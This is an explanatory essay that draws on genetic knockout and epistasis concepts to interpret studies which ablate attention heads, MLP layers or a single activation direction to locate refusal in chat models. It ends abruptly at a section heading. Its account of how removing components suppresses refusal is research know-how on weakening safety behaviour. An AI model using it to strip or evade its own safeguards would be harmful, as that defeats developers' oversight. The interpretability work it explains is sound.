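# What single-component knockouts reveal about how redundantly language models encode refusal

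## What a knockout is in genetics and in a language model

Chat models such as Llama and Qwen refuse requests that their developers class as harmful. To find out which part of a model produces these refusals, researchers often borrow a method from genetics, the knockout. They remove one part, run the model again and check whether it still refuses. The results look contradictory. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) erased one direction from the internal activations of each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. This was the direction along which harmful and harmless requests differ on average, and erasing it made refusal rates fall sharply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) switched off each of the 336 attention heads in a small Qwen model, one at a time, and found no change in the refusal rate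 for any of them.

Geneticists faced the problem of interpreting knockouts decades before language model researchers did. If an animal loses a trait when researchers remove a gene, that gene may have produced the trait directly, supplied a step that nothing else could, or been only the largest of several contributors. If the animal keeps the trait, it may never have needed the gene for it, or other genes may compensate for the loss. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know exactly what they removed and what their final measurement can detect.

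### How a transformer builds its output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. For a vector x that enters a layer at some position in the text, Arditi and colleagues write the layer's work as two additions:

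x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at all earlier positions)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Both steps compute something from the vector and add the result to it instead of overwriting it, so a running sum builds up at every position. This sum is called the residual stream, and at any one position, earlier layers affect later ones only through it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

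The attention step moves information between positions. Its heads run in parallel, and each one weights the earlier tokens, copies information from those with high weight and adds its output to the stream. Kwon's model has 28 layers of 12 heads, for a total of 336. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the stream.

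Heads, MLP layers and neurons all count as components because an experimenter can isolate and remove what any one of them contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to such experiments, recommend starting with large components and moving to smaller ones. Because the components' outputs are added together, removing one is simple, but every later component then receives a different sum and may respond differently. The experimenter observes how the rest of the model behaves with a changed input and has to infer the removed component's contribution from that.

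### How developers train refusal and researchers score it

A model does not refuse reliably after pretraining alone. Developers add the behaviour afterwards, usually by fine-tuning the model on example answers and then by reinforcement learning or a related method that rewards preferred answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI long trained its models either to comply fully or to decline outright with, for example, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a response's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. An unsafe answer therefore earns nothing, but a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still earn a substantial reward. A model trained this way has no sharp line between refusing and complying. Arditi and colleagues and Kwon studied open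 models that mostly refuse outright, in the older way.

The training method also affects where in a model refusal is located. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with three methods on largely matched data. The base Llama-3.1-8B complied with 65.5% of the harmful requests in one test set. The rate was 34.3% after plain fine-tuning, 6.7% after fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, and 1.2% after preference optimization. In the same order, the components with the largest effect on refusal in this model shifted from attention heads towards MLP layers. The researchers trained these models themselves on modest datasets, so the pattern may not carry over to commercial models, but it is reason enough not to assume that refusal is in the same place in every language model.

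Models also decline questions they lack the knowledge to answer, and developers can train this behaviour separately from safety refusals. The two behaviours overlap inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) scored every attention head of three tuned models for both, and heads that aligned with one kind of refusal tended to align with the other.

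Arditi and colleagues scored each response in two ways. The refusal score is 1 if the response contains a stock phrase such as "As an AI" and 0 otherwise. The safety score comes from a second model, Llama Guard 2, which labels the response safe or unsafe. The refusal score alone would be misleading, because a damaged model also stops producing these phrases. When Kwon zeroed the first layer's attention step, refusal phrases disappeared completely, but the responses contained strings of nonsense words.

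Phrase matching detects refusals less well in newer models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) notes that Llama 2 opened its refusals in a few fixed ways, whereas Qwen 3 begins its reasoning with "Okay," whether or not it then refuses. The paper instead used two language models as judges, which agreed with each other 84% of the time. Agreement depends heavily on what is being judged. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), different judges' measurements correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, but at 0.356 for harmful compliance on borderline responses. Part of the difficulty is that judges need rules for ambiguous responses, and different rules would give different refusal rates for the same model. The judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), for example, followed written criteria that count a disclaimer followed by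 the requested instructions as compliance, and an on-topic answer without usable specifics as refusal.

All of these methods classify each response as a refusal or not. The underlying quantity, the refusal margin, is graded and measures how far the model's output scores favour refusing over complying. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested a Llama model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which it tends to answer with a letter where it might otherwise refuse. Removing the attention heads that push the answer letter raised the probability of a refusal token more than sixfold, from below 0.01 to about 0.05, but a yes-or-no count of refusals would barely change.

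### Ways of removing a component

Researchers call removing a component from a language model "ablation." They replace the component's value with another while the model runs, but Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that the field has no consensus on which value to use.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of texts, which removes what was specific to the current prompt but keeps what is typical. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a model. Resample ablation uses the same component's output on a different prompt, and is the most precise of these methods when that prompt is well chosen. For example, swapping outputs between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden reveals the components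 that handle the difference between the two politicians, but misses those that only register that the sentence is about a political leader. Similarly, in a refusal experiment, swapping outputs between harmful and harmless requests reveals components that respond to the difference, but misses those that both requests need.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the standard objection from earlier work, that zeros and averages push the model into states that no real text would produce. Later components may then fail because their input is unusual, regardless of what the removed component did. How much this matters varies. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zeros and means on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance dropped by about 41%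 with zeros and 36% with means, compared with 6% when five random heads were set to zero. The choice between zeros and means hardly changed the conclusion for those heads, but whether the same holds for refusal has to be checked separately.

Removal can also be partial. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of reasoning models, multiplied a head's output by a factor. A factor of 0 removes the head, a factor between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a factor above 1 amplifies it.

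### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

If removing a component makes refusal disappear, that component was necessary, at least for the prompts tested. To test whether a component is sufficient, the researcher starts from a run in which the behaviour is absent, copies in the component's value from a run in which it is present, and checks whether the behaviour appears. *how to think about activation patching*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of copying one head's value from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the head held the information about the landmark. But several heads may hold that information at once, in which case any one of them is sufficient and no single one is necessary.

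Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two extremes with logic gates. An AND gate needs both inputs, so removing either one breaks the output, and if both are missing, restoring only one doesn't repair it. An OR gate needs only one input, so removing one has no effect, and if both are missing, restoring one is enough. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add the ADDER gate, which sums its inputs, so each removal weakens the output. They show that removal experiments can recover all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, but not of OR gates. When they sorted real circuits into gates, the OR gates typically joined several backup paths for one function. Most circuit searches rely on removal, so they tend to miss these redundant parts.

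### Knockouts, knockdowns and Muller's classes

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA and, in most cases, translates into a protein. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) defines a knockout as a genetic change that aims to abolish a gene's function, and a knockdown as an intervention on DNA, RNA or protein that reduces the amount of working gene product. A typical knockdown leaves the gene in place and blocks or destroys its RNA. Many knockouts have no visible effect. The paper cites an estimate that yeast needs only about 20% of its protein-coding genes to grow in the laboratory. It connects this robustness with canalization, the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite disturbance.

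The definition of a knockout includes the word "aims" because an intended knockout can leave the component working. *Probability of phenotypically detectable protein damage by ENU-induced mutations* examined 60 mutations that should each have destroyed a gene with a well-known mutant appearance. Fourteen of them (23%) did not produce the expected defect, and half of those fourteen probably left at least one version of the protein untouched. Kwon also worried that the code for knocking out the 336 heads was removing nothing, and checked the logits. Zeroing a single head shifted them by a distance of about 23, and zeroing a whole attention layer shifted them by about 123, so the removals were real and refusal had survived them.

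In 1932, Hermann Muller, who irradiated fruit flies with X-rays, proposed a classification of mutations by their effect on a gene's function. Warnecke (2026) explains it in modern terms in *Actually, what is a gain-of-function mutation?* An amorphic mutation abolishes the gene's effect, and a hypomorphic mutation weakens it. Geneticists now call these full and partial loss of function. Flies with the hypomorphic *apricot* or *eosin* mutation, for example, have paler eyes than normal. Extra copies of the mutant gene deepen the colour, which shows that the gene still does its usual job, but poorly. Muller had other classes for mutations that strengthen a gene's effect or give it a new one, and for antimorphs, which work against the normal function. The textbook example of an antimorph is a mutation in a protein that assembles into complexes, where one faulty copy can spoil the whole complex.

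An antimorph can do more harm than having no gene at all. Sijacic, Wang and Liu (2011), in *Recessive Antimorphic Alleles Overcome Functionally Redundant Loci to Reveal TSO1 Function*, studied *TSO1*, a gene of the plant *Arabidopsis* whose mutants fell into two groups. Plants with a truncated or missing protein had normal-looking flowers but poor fertility, while plants with a single altered building block in the protein hardly formed floral organs at all. The severe defects arose because the altered protein interfered with a related gene, *SOL2*, which can otherwise make up for the loss of *TSO1* in the flower. When the researchers cut the mutant gene's RNA to about 15% in the severe group, the flowers became nearly normal. The cut would have had no effect if the mutation had already removed all of the gene's function. Plants that lacked both genes resembled the severe mutants. *Mutations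 in Conserved Residues of the C. elegans microRNA Argonaute ALG-1* describes a similar case in a worm, where having one copy of the mutant gene was worse than having none of its protein.

Ablation carries the same risk. A zeroed head still adds zeros to the sum, and if later components depend on its usual background output, the zeros may disrupt them much as the altered plant protein disrupted *SOL2*. The fall in refusal would then overstate the head's own contribution. Scaling down a head's output is closer to a hypomorph, and it helps for the same reason *apricot* helped Muller, which is that a response that changes with the dose is easier to interpret than a collapse.

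### Three circuits that fail alike

Even removing a component perfectly may not show what it was doing. For example, a model might refuse whenever its refusal margin is above zero, and have a margin of −4 when there is no sign of harm and +6 on a harmful request. At least three arrangements of two components, A and B, would produce these margins.

In the first arrangement, A detects the harm and adds 10 to the margin on its own, while B has nothing to do with refusal. This is localization, because the removed component itself carries the function. In a chain, A detects the harm and writes a signal into the residual stream, and B reads the signal and adds the 10. This is the missing-backup reading, because A doesn't add to the margin directly but nothing can replace it. In an unequal pair, A adds 7 and B adds 3, independently. This is masking, because B contributes to refusal, but the model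 still refuses without it since A alone keeps the margin above zero.

| Circuit | Reading | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part does everything | Localization | +6 | −4 | +6 | −4 |
| Chain | Missing backup | +6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Unequal pair | Masking | +6 | −1 | +3 | −4 |

Removing A ends refusal in every row. An experimenter who ran only that knockout could conclude each time that refusal resides in A, but this would be correct in only one row. Biologists have long been tempted to draw similar conclusions. According to *Beyond Mendel* (2026), the idea of one gene for one trait still shapes research, although it cannot explain most continuous variation.

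Removing B also ends refusal in the chain, which distinguishes the chain from the single part and the unequal pair. In those two cases, the model still refuses without B and stops refusing when both A and B are removed, so an experimenter who records only whether the model refuses cannot tell them apart. Only the margin shows the difference. Removing B lowers it to +3 in the unequal pair but leaves it at +6 in the single-part case, where B does not contribute to refusal.

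A test of sufficiency does not distinguish the three circuits either. If the experimenter runs the model on a harmless request and copies in A's value from a harmful one, the model refuses in all three, since in the chain B is intact and receives the copied signal. Copying in B's value alone also produces refusal in the chain. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a component's value already reflects everything computed before it, so a late link in a chain can look like the whole mechanism.

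If A and B each added 7 instead, removing either one alone would leave the margin at +3 and the model would still refuse, even though its refusal depends entirely on the two together. This could explain the puzzle of the 336 heads. But Kwon's result would look the same if the heads contributed little to refusal and most of it came from the MLP layers, which Kwon did not remove.

Real components may also adjust when another is removed. Suppose that in the unequal pair, B rises from 3 to 5 once A is gone. The margin falls only to +1, the model still refuses, and a screen of single removals misses A, the stronger contributor. Removing A lowers the margin by 5 and removing B lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by 10. That is 2 more than the single removals predict, a discrepancy geneticists call epistasis.

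## Duplicate genes and double knockouts

Researchers measure epistasis by removing two components separately and then together. Geneticists have paid particular attention to duplicate genes in these double knockouts, because genes that began as copies of each other may still be able to substitute for each other. If they can, knocking out either one has little effect, and only knocking out both reveals what the pair does.

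### How duplicate genes arise and persist

A whole genome can double when a cell fails to divide or when two species interbreed, and errors in DNA replication or recombination can duplicate shorter stretches. Genes in one genome that arose by duplication are called paralogs. Mutations disable a large fraction of them over time. According to *Single-cell imaging of protein dynamics of paralogs reveals sources of gene retention*, the rest persist mainly because the organism benefits from the extra product or from having a backup, because the two genes divide the original functions between them, or because one of them takes on a new function. A pair that has divided the original functions offers little protection against the loss of either gene, since each does something the other cannot.

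*Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast* (Dean, Davis and colleagues, 2008) measured the growth of yeast strains that lacked one or both members of a duplicate pair, and concluded that pairs can stay substantially redundant for about 100 million years. It is not obvious why they last so long, because a mutation that disables one gene does the organism little harm as long as the other works, so redundant pairs ought to be short-lived. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* (Li, Yuan and Zhang, 2010) examined about 500 yeast pairs and found that duplicates back each other up only if their functions overlap.

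Overlap in function may be a better guide than common ancestry to which components back each other up. Boldhaus, Greil and Klemm (2011), in *Prediction of lethal and synthetically lethal knock-outs in regulatory networks*, simulated networks of 20 nodes that switch one another on and off. Some networks had random wiring. Others grew by repeatedly duplicating a node and then adding and deleting some of its connections, and at equal density these had fewer nodes whose loss alone destroyed the network's stable state. The researchers then tried to predict synthetic lethality, in which a system tolerates either of two losses but not both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the overlap between two nodes' targets scored 0.90 in one set of duplication-grown networks, while their evolutionary distance scored 0.60. Two attention heads that write similar information into the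 residual stream could back each other up in the same way, even though heads do not arise by duplication.

### Two interchangeable genes in zebrafish

Piezo genes encode channels in the cell membrane that open under mechanical force and let in calcium and other ions. Zebrafish have three of these genes. Many tissues, including bone, use both *piezo1* and *piezo2a*, while *piezo2b* is active only in the nervous system. In *Piezo1 mutant zebrafish as a model of idiopathic scoliosis* (2024), Aramaki, Watanabe and Kondo knocked out *piezo1* and *piezo2a* with CRISPR, which uses a short guide RNA to cut DNA at a chosen site. A fish inherits one copy, or allele, of each gene from each parent, so crossing the mutants produced fish with different numbers of working alleles.

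| Working *piezo1* alleles | Working *piezo2a* alleles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Viable and fertile |
| 2 | 0 | Viable and fertile |
| 1 | 0 | Normal, reaches adulthood |
| 0 | 1 | Normal, reaches adulthood |
| 0 | 0 | Dead by day 11 |

The double mutants were still alive on day 8 but had short, curved bodies and missing or malformed vertebrae. A normal fish has four working alleles across the two genes, and any one of them is enough. Single knockouts alone would have shown no sign that either gene helps build bone.

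To avoid the early deaths and study older fish, Aramaki and colleagues used fish that lacked one of the genes and knocked out the other in only some of their cells. The spines of these fish began to bend near the tail at about 17 days. Severe curvature followed in more than 80% of them when the partly removed gene was *piezo1* and in about 50% when it was *piezo2a*.

Neither gene's RNA level changed significantly when the other was missing. Aramaki and colleagues therefore ruled out transcriptional adaptation, in which a cell responds to a damaged gene by making more RNA from related genes, and concluded that the two genes overlap in function. On this account, the remaining gene was already making enough channels, so nothing in the fish adjusts to the loss.

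Deleting just 11 of Piezo1's amino acids did more damage than knocking out the gene entirely. The deletion nearly abolished the current through the Piezo1 channel, and all fish with this mutation developed a curved spine as they grew, while fish with no functional Piezo1 had straight spines. The altered protein may join with Piezo2a to form mixed channels that work poorly, so that one mutation impairs both genes. Aramaki and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it resembles what happened in the *TSO1* mutants in *Arabidopsis*, whose altered protein interfered with a related gene.

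### Does the backup have to change?

In other pairs, losing one gene does alter its paralog. Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*, measured protein levels in human cell lines that each lacked a single gene. They confirmed the loss of the protein for 23 genes, which gave 46 pairs to test. The partner protein increased in 14 pairs and decreased in 3. Because they had chosen genes likely to show compensation, they also searched 930 tumours for genes that had lost one of their two alleles. Among 5,128 paralog pairs, the partner protein was more abundant after the loss in 12% and less abundant in 10%.

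The decreases probably have a physical cause in some cases. The proteins GMPPA and GMPPB, for example, work as a joined pair, and GMPPA may become unstable when GMPPB is scarce. Knocking out such a gene also lowers the level of its paralog, so the damage overstates what the gene did alone. Pairs in which the partner increased were much more likely to be synthetic lethal. But in nearly four fifths of the tumour comparisons, the partner did not change detectably. A stable partner is therefore no evidence against backup, as *piezo1* and *piezo2a* illustrate.

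### Compensation in one direction only

Two paralogs may also compensate for each other unequally. The zebrafish genes *tfap2a* and *tfap2c* help to form the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that develops into pigment cells, parts of the skull and other tissues. Dooley, Wali and colleagues (2019), in *The gene regulatory basis of genetic compensation during neural crest induction*, bred fish with every combination of working and broken alleles. Embryos that lacked both genes formed no neural crest. Those that lacked only *tfap2c* looked normal, whereas those that lacked only *tfap2a* had fewer pigment cells and later developed defects of the face and skull. Judging by the embryos' appearance, *tfap2a* can fully replace *tfap2c*, but *tfap2c* can only partly replace *tfap2a*. The single knockouts alone would suggest that only *tfap2a* helps to form the neural crest.

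A single working allele of *tfap2c* was enough to start the neural crest in embryos without *tfap2a*. These embryos lost only a few more pigment cells than those with two *tfap2c* alleles, and the difference became visible only at 48 hours. But when Dooley and colleagues measured gene activity at earlier stages, they found abnormal levels in many genes that *tfap2* controls. The embryo's form was too coarse a measurement to reveal this disruption.

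### Screening pairs of genes in human cells

The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky coined the term "synthetic lethality" in 1946 to describe two fruit fly chromosomes that were harmless individually but lethal together, according to *Synthetic Genetic Targeting of Genome Instability in Cancer*. Cancer researchers now search for pairs of genes with this relationship because a tumour that has already lost one gene may die if a drug blocks the other, while healthy cells survive. Screens that knock out one gene at a time can't find these pairs.

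In *A compendium of synthetic lethal gene pairs*, Harle, Offord and colleagues (2025) tested 472 gene pairs in 27 cell lines from melanoma, lung cancer and pancreatic cancer. They used viruses to deliver two guide RNAs to each cell, one for each gene in the pair. For the single knockouts, they paired one gene's guide with a guide that cuts DNA outside any gene, so these cells also had two cuts. After 28 days, they sequenced the surviving cells. A guide pair indicated synthetic lethality if it had become rarer than the two single knockouts would predict.

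Of the pairs tested, 117 (25%) were synthetic lethal in at least one cell line. The rate for arbitrary pairs would be much lower, because Harle and colleagues selected pairs they expected to interact, many of them close paralogs whose counterparts in flies and worms are essential. Even among these pairs, none was a hit in all 27 lines. Four were hits in 25 lines, but more than half of the 117 were hits in only one to five. *Combinatorial CRISPR screen identifies fitness effects of gene paralogues* (Thompson, Ranzani and colleagues, 2021) reported similar results from an earlier screen, in which 105 of 1,191 combinations reduced growth, 27 of them in several cell lines.

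Part of this variation comes from how active the two genes are in a given cell line. Lung and pancreatic cancer cells have little *NAA11*, and losing its paralog *NAA10* alone harms them. Melanoma cells have plenty of *NAA11* and tolerate the loss of *NAA10*, but they grow poorly when both are lost. Knocking out *NAA10* alone therefore makes it look dispensable in one tissue and without a backup in another, although it may do the same job in both. If the activity of heads or layers varies across language models in the same way, a component could appear essential for refusal in one model and irrelevant in another.

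Screening results also depend on technique. Esmaeili Anvar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening*, reanalysed five paralog screens with a single method and found 388 synthetic lethal pairs, of which only 26 were hits in more than one study. Some of the disagreement arose because the studies had largely tested different pairs, but they also differed in how reliably they reproduced their own hits across cell lines. The strongest pairs hold up. *A next-generation dual guide CRISPR system for genetic interaction library screening* reports a follow-up on two of them, *CNOT7* with *CNOT8* and *ASF1A* with *ASF1B*. The researchers confirmed that the proteins were gone and found that single knockouts had little or no effect on growth, while double knockouts reduced it significantly.

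Larger groups of genes are harder to test. If each guide disables its gene in 80% of cells, only about half lose all three genes in a triple knockout, and the other cells can hide a severe effect. Removing three genes may also have no more effect than removing two of them. In a leukaemia cell line, Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues found that none of the three *RAS* genes was essential alone. Removing *KRAS* and *NRAS* together killed cells, and so did removing all three, but *HRAS* showed no interaction with either of the others. The cell death in the triple knockout therefore almost certainly comes from losing *KRAS* and *NRAS*.

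### Maps of yeast double mutants

Yeast is simple enough for researchers to test nearly every pair of genes. *Analysing the yeast complexome* describes a global map that covers most of the roughly 18 million possible pairs. It contains about 550,000 negative interactions, in which the double mutant grows worse than expected, and about 350,000 positive ones, in which it grows better, so roughly one pair in twenty interacts. Essential genes have more interactions than others. *mSphere of Influence*, a commentary on the map, singles out this result as one that only a survey of the whole network could reveal. Deleting an essential gene kills the yeast, so researchers instead use versions that fail at high temperature, and these may keep some of the gene's function.

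All of these counts depend on how much growth the researchers expected from the double mutant. If losing either of two genes slows growth, losing both will usually slow it further, even if the genes work independently.

### The formula for epistasis

Let m₀ be a measurement on the intact system, m_A and m_B the measurements without component A or B, and m_AB the measurement without both. On an additive scale, the expected effect of the joint loss is the sum of the effects of the single losses, and epistasis is

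ε = (m_AB − m₀) − [(m_A − m₀) + (m_B − m₀)] = m_AB − m_A − m_B + m₀

For the adjusting pair described earlier, in which B contributes more to refusal once A is removed, ε = −4 − 1 − 3 + 6 = −2.

On a multiplicative scale, each loss leaves a fraction of the original value, and the expected result of both losses is the product of the two fractions. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* (Chitra, Arnold and Raphael, 2025) sets the intact value to 1 and defines epistasis as the ratio m_AB / (m_A × m_B). A ratio of 1 means no epistasis. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, so the multiplicative formula is the additive one applied to log m.

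The same double mutant can show positive epistasis on the additive scale and negative epistasis on the multiplicative scale. Suppose one mutation reduces growth to 0.8 of normal and another reduces it to 0.7. The additive rule predicts 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.50 for the double mutant, and the multiplicative rule predicts 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A double mutant that grows at 0.53 is above the additive prediction and below the multiplicative one.

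Many geneticists use a third formula, m_AB − m_A × m_B, which Chitra and colleagues call "chimeric" because it multiplies to get the expected value but subtracts to measure the deviation from it. For two genes, it always gives the interaction the same sign as the multiplicative ratio does, but can give a different size. For three genes, the signs can also differ, as they did for about 28% of triples in simulations with random values. Switching to the multiplicative formula reversed the sign of 12% of 7,957 published three-gene interactions in yeast.

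Researchers usually choose a rule on the principle that two randomly chosen genes probably have little to do with each other, so a good rule predicts most double mutants correctly. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) compared rules on a yeast dataset of more than 20 million single and double mutants. Where the healthier of the two single mutants grew at 72% of the normal rate, the multiplicative prediction was off by −0.8 percentage points in the median case. The additive prediction was 9.8 points too low, and a rule that predicts the same growth as the weaker single mutant was 16.8 points too high. Two mathematical models of cell growth, in which cells divide limited resources between interdependent processes, also approximately produced the multiplicative rule.

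Refusal needs a different scale because components add their outputs to the residual stream. The additive formula suits the refusal margin, which is close to that sum, but not refusal rates or probabilities, which change along a curve or in a step as the margin changes.

### Parallel routes and chains

The sign of epistasis indicates how two parts are connected. If they lie on parallel routes to the same result, each can make up for the loss of the other, so losing both does more harm than the single losses predict, and epistasis is negative. If they are steps in the same pathway, losing one breaks the pathway and losing the other does no further harm, so losing both does less harm than predicted, and epistasis is positive.

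The margins in the earlier three-circuit example partly follow this pattern. The chain's margin fell from +6 to −4 whichever part was missing, which gives ε = −4 + 4 + 4 + 6 = +10. The unequal pair, with contributions of 7 and 3, gives ε = −4 + 1 − 3 + 6 = 0, and the circuit in which A does everything also gives 0. Two parts that contribute independently to refusal have no epistasis in the margin, even though they are parallel. Negative epistasis appears in the margin only if one part contributes more when the other is missing, or if the two together contribute less than the sum of what each could contribute alone.

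Geneticists also know of cases where negative epistasis occurs without parallel routes. *Synthetic Lethality between Gene Defects Affecting a Single Non-essential Molecular Pathway* (Zinovyev et al., 2013) cites estimates that 9% or 14% of clusters of negative interactions in yeast lie within a single pathway. One cause is mutations that weaken a step without removing it. Suppose each of two mutations halves the flow through a different step of a two-step chain, and the cell needs 30% of the normal flow to live. The cell survives either mutation alone, which leaves 50%, but dies with both, which leave 25%. The pair is synthetic lethal even though its members work in sequence. Researchers who weaken attention heads instead of removing them could see the same pattern.

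A chain can also contain a step with its own backup, or a protein complex that tolerates the loss of one part but not two. Zinovyev and colleagues describe another mechanism in DNA repair. The yeast protein Rad54 moves a toxic, partly repaired intermediate forward to the next step, while Srs2 returns it to the previous one, from which a slower alternative pathway can complete the repair. A cell that lacks one of these proteins can still use the other to process the intermediate. If it lacks both, the intermediate accumulates and kills the cell, even though the pathway itself is not essential.

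Positive epistasis can also mislead simply because a measurement has a lowest possible value. The proteasome, which breaks down unwanted proteins, has several essential subunits. Losing any one of them is already about as harmful as the screen can register, so losing two appears no worse, and the two seem to form a chain. Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues recommend treating such pairs as untestable. Refusal rates have the same limitation. If removing either of two independent components brings the refusal rate to zero, removing both cannot lower it further.

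Strong interactions of either sign suggest that two genes are related. Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues found that large deviations from the multiplicative rule, in both directions, were significantly more common between genes in the same biological process than between genes in different ones. The sign is weaker evidence of how the genes are arranged in pathways. *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps* gives the standard interpretation but cautions that two genes with a negative interaction may still work in the same pathway.

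### What a threshold does to the evidence

A yes-or-no measurement can show epistasis where none exists. Suppose a model refuses when its margin is above zero, and two components each add 4 to a baseline of −2. The intact margin is 6. Removing either component lowers it to 2, and removing both lowers it to −2. Each removal lowers the margin by 4 whether or not the other component is present, so ε = −2 − 2 − 2 + 6 = 0. But the model still refuses after either single removal and complies only after both. An experimenter who records only refusals would see synthetic lethality and might conclude that each component takes over when the other fails.

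Using probabilities does not solve the problem. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), converts a margin m into a probability of refusing, so the three margins become 0.998, 0.881 and 0.119. Each single removal lowers the probability by about 0.117, and removing both lowers it by 0.878, nearly four times the sum of the single effects. The curve is almost flat far above zero and steep near it, so removing the second component seems to matter far more than removing the first. Taking the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), recovers the margins, where the effects add. The margin can't be recovered from a count of refusals on a single prompt, because every margin above zero gives the same answer.

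The threshold can also hide a real contributor, as it hid B in the earlier unequal pair. If A adds 5 and B adds 2 to a baseline of −3, the model refuses with A and complies without it, whether or not B is present. A looks like the only contributor, although B supplies two sevenths of the total push towards refusal.

This conclusion depends on the baseline, which will differ from prompt to prompt. On a more obviously harmful request, the rest of the model might contribute −1 instead of −3, and the same two components would then look like a redundant pair.

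| Contributions of A and B | Baseline | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | −2 | +6, refuses | +2, refuses | +2, refuses | −2, complies | Synthetic lethality |
| 5 and 2 | −3 | +4, refuses | −1, complies | +2, refuses | −3, complies | Only A matters |
| 5 and 2 | −1 | +6, refuses | +1, refuses | +4, refuses | −1, complies | Synthetic lethality |

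Epistasis in the margin is zero in every row. Harle and colleagues noticed something similar in their cancer cell lines. Interactions often varied in strength between lines, and a fixed cut-off for calling hits made some small differences look like the presence or absence of an interaction. For example, the pair *CNOT7* and *CNOT8* scored −0.455 in one line, just short of the −0.5 threshold for a hit.

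### Removing pairs of neurons in a simulated worm

Double knockouts also work on networks of neurons, where the function is a behaviour. The worm *C. elegans* suits them because biologists have mapped its wiring. Towlson and Barabási (2019), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, used that map to simulate removing every pair among 279 neurons. They treated the neurons that sense gentle touch as inputs and 95 body muscles as outputs, then calculated how many muscles the inputs could control independently of one another. In the intact worm, the number was 89.

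Of the 38,781 pairs, 5,428 reduced this number when removed. Almost all of these included at least one of the 20 neurons whose removal alone reduced control. Another pair consisted of both touch neurons that served as inputs, so removing it left no signal to pass on. Only 57 pairs, about one in 590 of those that could have qualified, were synthetic in the geneticists' sense, meaning that removing either neuron alone had no effect but removing both reduced control. In one other pair, made up of the neurons AS11 and RID, removing AS11 alone reduced control from 89 muscles to 88, and removing RID as well reduced it to 87, although removing RID alone had no effect.

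The wiring explains why these pairs fail together. Two muscles near the tail receive connections from only four neurons, which probably carry three independent signals between them. Removing either VA09 or VA10, two of these neurons, leaves at least two signals, one for each muscle. Removing both probably leaves only one, and the worm can no longer control the two muscles separately. Other pairs combine one of these motor neurons with a neuron further upstream that feeds several of them. A search limited to look-alike neurons would miss these pairs because they are not two similar neurons working in parallel.

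The remaining neurons in the simulation keep the same connections after a loss, and control survives because the intact network had more signals than it needed, much as the zebrafish had more *piezo* alleles than it needed. The method calculates what the wiring permits and does not simulate how a worm would move, so the 57 pairs are predictions. But experiments show that such pairs exist in living worms. Towlson and Barabási cite earlier work in which worms lost the ability to crawl backwards when researchers destroyed two classes of neuron, AVA and AVD, but kept it when they destroyed only one.

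Some functions survive the loss of any pair of components. In another experiment that Towlson and Barabási cite, researchers destroyed four classes of chemical-sensing neurons, and the larvae entered a hardy form that they normally take only in harsh conditions, regardless of their actual environment. Destroying fewer of the four classes did not have this effect. The 336 attention heads in Kwon's model form 56,280 pairs, about 6.3 million triples and more than 520 million groups of four. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the groups get larger, so a researcher needs some idea of which heads work together before removing them jointly.

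## Losses that an organism compensates for

Zebrafish without *piezo1* develop a normal spine because *piezo2a* was already making enough channels. In other cases, losing a gene changes how the remaining genes work in a way that hides the damage. Geneticists began to suspect that such changes were common when they disabled the same genes in two different ways and got different results.

### When a knockdown does more harm than a knockout

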